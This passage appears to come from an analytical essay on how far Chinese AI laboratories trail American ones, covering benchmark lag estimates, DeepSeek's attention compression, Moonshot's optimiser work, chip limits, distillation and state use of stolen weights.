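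Kimi K3 made the strongest first impression. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 among text models on Arena, a company that has people compare models' answers. In July the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

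### How many months behind

Researchers express a gap in months by looking for the date when the best American model was about as good as the Chinese model is now. The result depends on which tests they choose and what they count as equally good.

The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resamples the test results many times and treats the open model as level if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

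That standard is generous. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, already five months old by then, had scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore fails the stricter test against Gemini 3 Pro, although the uncertainty range for its score, about 148 to 159, includes Gemini 3 Pro's score.

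Epoch AI was comparing open models with closed ones, but the strongest open models in this period were Chinese. Epoch also compared models by country, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Every model at the frontier in that time was American.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it evaluated the model in April. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

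probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Even a lag that sounds short can therefore make a large difference to a user with hard tasks.

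On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be only two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, but CAISI isn't disinterested. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement by the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates".

CAISI's later findings were more favourable to China. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them on the institute's own cyber tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most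 of 2025.

By October the gap in cyber tasks had stopped narrowing, and it may have widened. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This estimate comes from a different set of tests, so the change since July may not be real.

The figures from late November are harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since June. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap was nine points, with Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Tom's Hardware also gives a nine-month estimate of the lag, without a source.

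### Whether the tests flatter Chinese models

When developers prepare a model for well-known tests, intentionally or not, its scores overstate what it can do elsewhere. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The blogger gleech had also suggested that Chinese models may do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

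CAISI's two coding tests seem to confirm this. SWE-bench Verified is public, whereas PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, is CAISI's own and has never been public:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and by 36 on PortBench, the private one. However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The table is good evidence that public tests understate the gap, but it offers little evidence that Chinese developers trained for those tests more than American developers did.

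Kimi K3 looked close to American models on one measure and far behind them on another. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that the American models K3 seemed to match were between 7 and 49 days older, which would put the lag at a matter of weeks. Within days, the British and American institutes tested K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), using tests that included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

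Other evidence points the opposite way. In November the Israeli company A Security tested models on web applications it had built for the test, so no developer could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in each run, more than any of the five American models tested, none of which was Anthropic's. But each application had only 14 flaws, so the gap between 93 per cent and the next-best score, 86 per cent, is about one flaw. The result shows that Chinese models are very good at finding ordinary flaws in websites, which is easier than attacking a modern browser.

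Some of the gap on private tests may also come from how testers run the models. Testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting could lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two tests.

A lag of six months or so also appears on a test that developers are unlikely to have prepared for. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

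### A method that others adopted

Benchmark scores can't show whether a laboratory understands why its models work. A new method that other developers choose to use is better evidence. DeepSeek introduced one such method, multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model in May 2024.

As a language model generates text, it compares each new token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, the server stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer of the model. The key is used in the comparison, and the value holds the information to pass on. DeepSeek's V3 model makes 128 such comparisons in parallel, and each would normally need a key and a value of 128 numbers, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, one token would take up 4 megabytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 400 GB. Eight H200 accelerators have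 1,130 GB of memory in total, which a few such conversations would fill.

DeepSeek trained its model to compress all the keys and values for a token into one list of 512 numbers, from which it could rebuild them. This alone would have saved memory but added arithmetic, because the server would have to rebuild every old key each time it wrote a new token. The server avoids this by changing the order in which it multiplies. If the new token's query is 3, the rebuilding factor is 4 and the compressed key is 5, the server can calculate 3 × (4 × 5), which rebuilds the key first, or (3 × 4) × 5, which adjusts the query and leaves the key compressed. Both give 60, but the second way adjusts one query for each new token instead of rebuilding the key for every old token.

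The shortcut conflicted with the usual way of recording word order, which Chinese researchers had published in 2021 and Meta had used in LLaMA. In this method, the model rotates each key by an amount that depends on its position. The rotation comes between the two multiplications and differs for every token, so the server can no longer combine the multiplications in advance. DeepSeek therefore kept the position in a separate, uncompressed list of 64 numbers.

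DeepSeek's method stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768, so 100,000 tokens take up 7 GB instead of 400 GB. The practical saving was smaller because other developers had already reduced memory use by letting several comparisons share keys and values. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, needed about seven times as much memory per token as DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 have adopted DeepSeek's method.

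Nobody could have designed this by copying files without understanding them. DeepSeek's engineers had to understand why an obvious saving would fail, find the algebra that made it work, and notice the problem that algebra caused.

Moonshot absorbed an outside idea about training and then improved it. In December 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan described Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into corrections to its weights). Muon calculates the correction for a whole grid of weights together, rather than for each weight separately as the usual optimiser does, and evens it out so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Jordan had tried it on small models.

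Moonshot found that the weights grew too large in longer runs, so it made them shrink slightly at every step and adjusted the size of the corrections to the shape of each grid. In February 2025 it reported that Muon needed about 52 per cent of the computing that the usual optimiser did. In a larger trial, the scores the model uses to compare tokens then grew without limit, so Moonshot added a safeguard that acts when a score exceeds 100. If a score reaches 400, for example, the training program halves both of the grids of weights that are multiplied to produce it, which cuts the score to a quarter. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that it had trained this way.

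An idea from an American blog post had thus become part of one of the largest published models in about seven months. Few examples show so directly how quickly a Chinese laboratory can absorb outside knowledge. However, Muon's benefit may be smaller than Moonshot claimed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) found that when older optimisers were tuned more carefully, the advantage of Muon and similar methods shrank to about 10 per cent at 1.2 billion weights.

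### Fewer chips and mostly home-trained staff

Chinese laboratories have had to work with less computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 accelerators, which were made for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers stored many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, limited the number of servers each token's data was sent to, and reserved part of every chip for communication. The final training run took about 57 days and would have cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour per accelerator, not counting experiments or staff.

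Epoch's tables allow a rough comparison with American models. Training compute here is in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations:

| Model | Released | Epoch score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 146 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 141 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 66 |
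| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 145 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 |

R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the computing, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth. The computing figures are estimates, and Epoch marks the one for GPT-5 as speculative. Followers also benefit from methods that have improved in the meantime, and they can use a larger model's answers in place of some of their own computing.

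The comparison with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, is fairer because OpenAI used about as much computing as Alibaba did and released its model within two weeks of Alibaba's. Alibaba's model scored five points higher. This doesn't prove that Alibaba was better at training, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and OpenAI had designed its model to run on a single accelerator. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese laboratories use their chips badly.

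But the laboratories' skill has not ended their shortage of computing power. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Moonshot and Alibaba have relied on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so part of their success depended on equipment that China didn't control.

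Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, a Hoover Institution study (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had at some time been affiliated with an American institution. Such records can miss internships, and a list of authors doesn't show whose ideas mattered most. Still, DeepSeek can't have relied on hiring a rival's engineers as much as the memory-chip maker CXMT allegedly did. Other laboratories have closer ties to the United States. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

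### Three explanations of the catch-up

Chinese laboratories may have kept within months of the frontier through their own research, by reading what Western researchers publish, or by extracting the abilities of American models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China attribute much of China's apparent progress to extraction. Moonshot says that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

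The explanations are hard to separate. With Muon, for example, Moonshot needed both Jordan's publication and its own experiments. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each source, since the three explanations imply different answers.

Published Western work was probably necessary for Chinese laboratories' progress, especially at the beginning, but the evidence suggests that it wasn't enough. European companies could read the same papers and buy better chips, yet Chinese companies produced most of the leading open models. If published work had been the main source of Chinese progress, the lag behind American companies should also have grown as those companies became more secretive. OpenAI withheld the architecture and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, but the British institute found that the gap in cyber tasks narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026.

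If the laboratories' progress came mainly from their own research, their methods should work for others and their progress should continue without access to American models. DeepSeek's attention method does work for others. No one could test whether progress would continue without that access until American companies began to block distillation effectively.

Early reports from that test somewhat favour extraction. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times. Moonshot also slowed down, and it turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, according to GSMinfo's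 *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a model four times the size of its predecessor could be late for many reasons. A delay also shows only that a laboratory had planned to use American answers, which it might replace within months by paying experts or using its own models.

The new American limits on computing complicate the test. Since 19 November, operators of many overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, though some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely. With a one-year interval, a model that is six months behind at release would be about 18 months behind when its successor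 arrives, compared with about a year behind under a six-month interval.

Researchers may still be able to separate the two effects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mainly affect post-training, and so intermediate releases, while the limits on computing affect the large initial training runs that flagship models need. Comparing companies may also help, because losing overseas computing should do less harm to Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have worked with Huawei on domestic systems, than to Moonshot and Alibaba.

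GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, is an early test of how much extraction matters, because Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and so needed no new flagship training run. Z.ai says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent testers find it no further behind the American frontier than GLM-5.2 was, extraction will look less important. If it and similar models trail by a year while open models from companies that never distilled Claude fall no further behind, the case that extraction matters will be much stronger. The comparison with those companies is needed because the American frontier could also pull away from everyone.

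Whatever the mix of the three explanations, the evidence on how well Chinese laboratories absorb technology is clearer than the evidence on how original they are. All three explanations require laboratories that can take in outside material quickly and train competitive models with it. Their persistent lag behind the American companies doesn't show that they fail to understand those companies' work, because a laboratory that stays about six months behind a moving frontier has to improve as fast as the frontier does.

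### Whether a state agency could use this skill

A Chinese intelligence agency that stole weights would not automatically gain DeepSeek's or Moonshot's abilities. What it needs from them depends on its plans.

To run the model for its own staff, the agency needs only a few engineers who can host large models, and the military's existing AI suppliers could probably provide them. State agencies also often buy technical skill. For example, i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking company, sold stolen data and hacking services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies, according to company files that leaked in February 2024.

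Training the model further, or using it to build a successor, requires people with scarcer skills, so the agency would probably have to bring in one of the leading laboratories. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and some laboratories may already have close ties to the military. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to Zhipu (now Z.ai) on the grounds that it was helping to modernise China's armed forces. The House committees' report has an annex on the company and the military's Cyberspace Force.

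Compelling a company to help is easier than making good use of its help. Any engineer who learns of the stolen file could leak the secret, which would tell the victim what it had lost. The agency might therefore tell only a few people and keep them away from the colleagues, data and computers that make their laboratory productive. Macrakis thought that secrecy had hampered the Stasi's scientific espionage in a similar way. The laboratory would also risk losing its foreign customers and its access to chips, and its best researchers might prefer to work on their own models.

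The agency could avoid some of these problems by handing the weights to the laboratory, much as the Stasi delivered chip designs to Carl Zeiss Jena. The laboratory could then distil from the weights directly. But the agency would lose control of the secret, and if several laboratories were competing for the weights, it would have to choose which to supply.

No public case shows a Chinese agency passing an American model to a laboratory, so how well the transfer would work is a matter of judgement. The divisions that Cheung and Lindsay described in the Chinese state would probably do little to stop an agency from running the weights, but much more to stop it from improving them.
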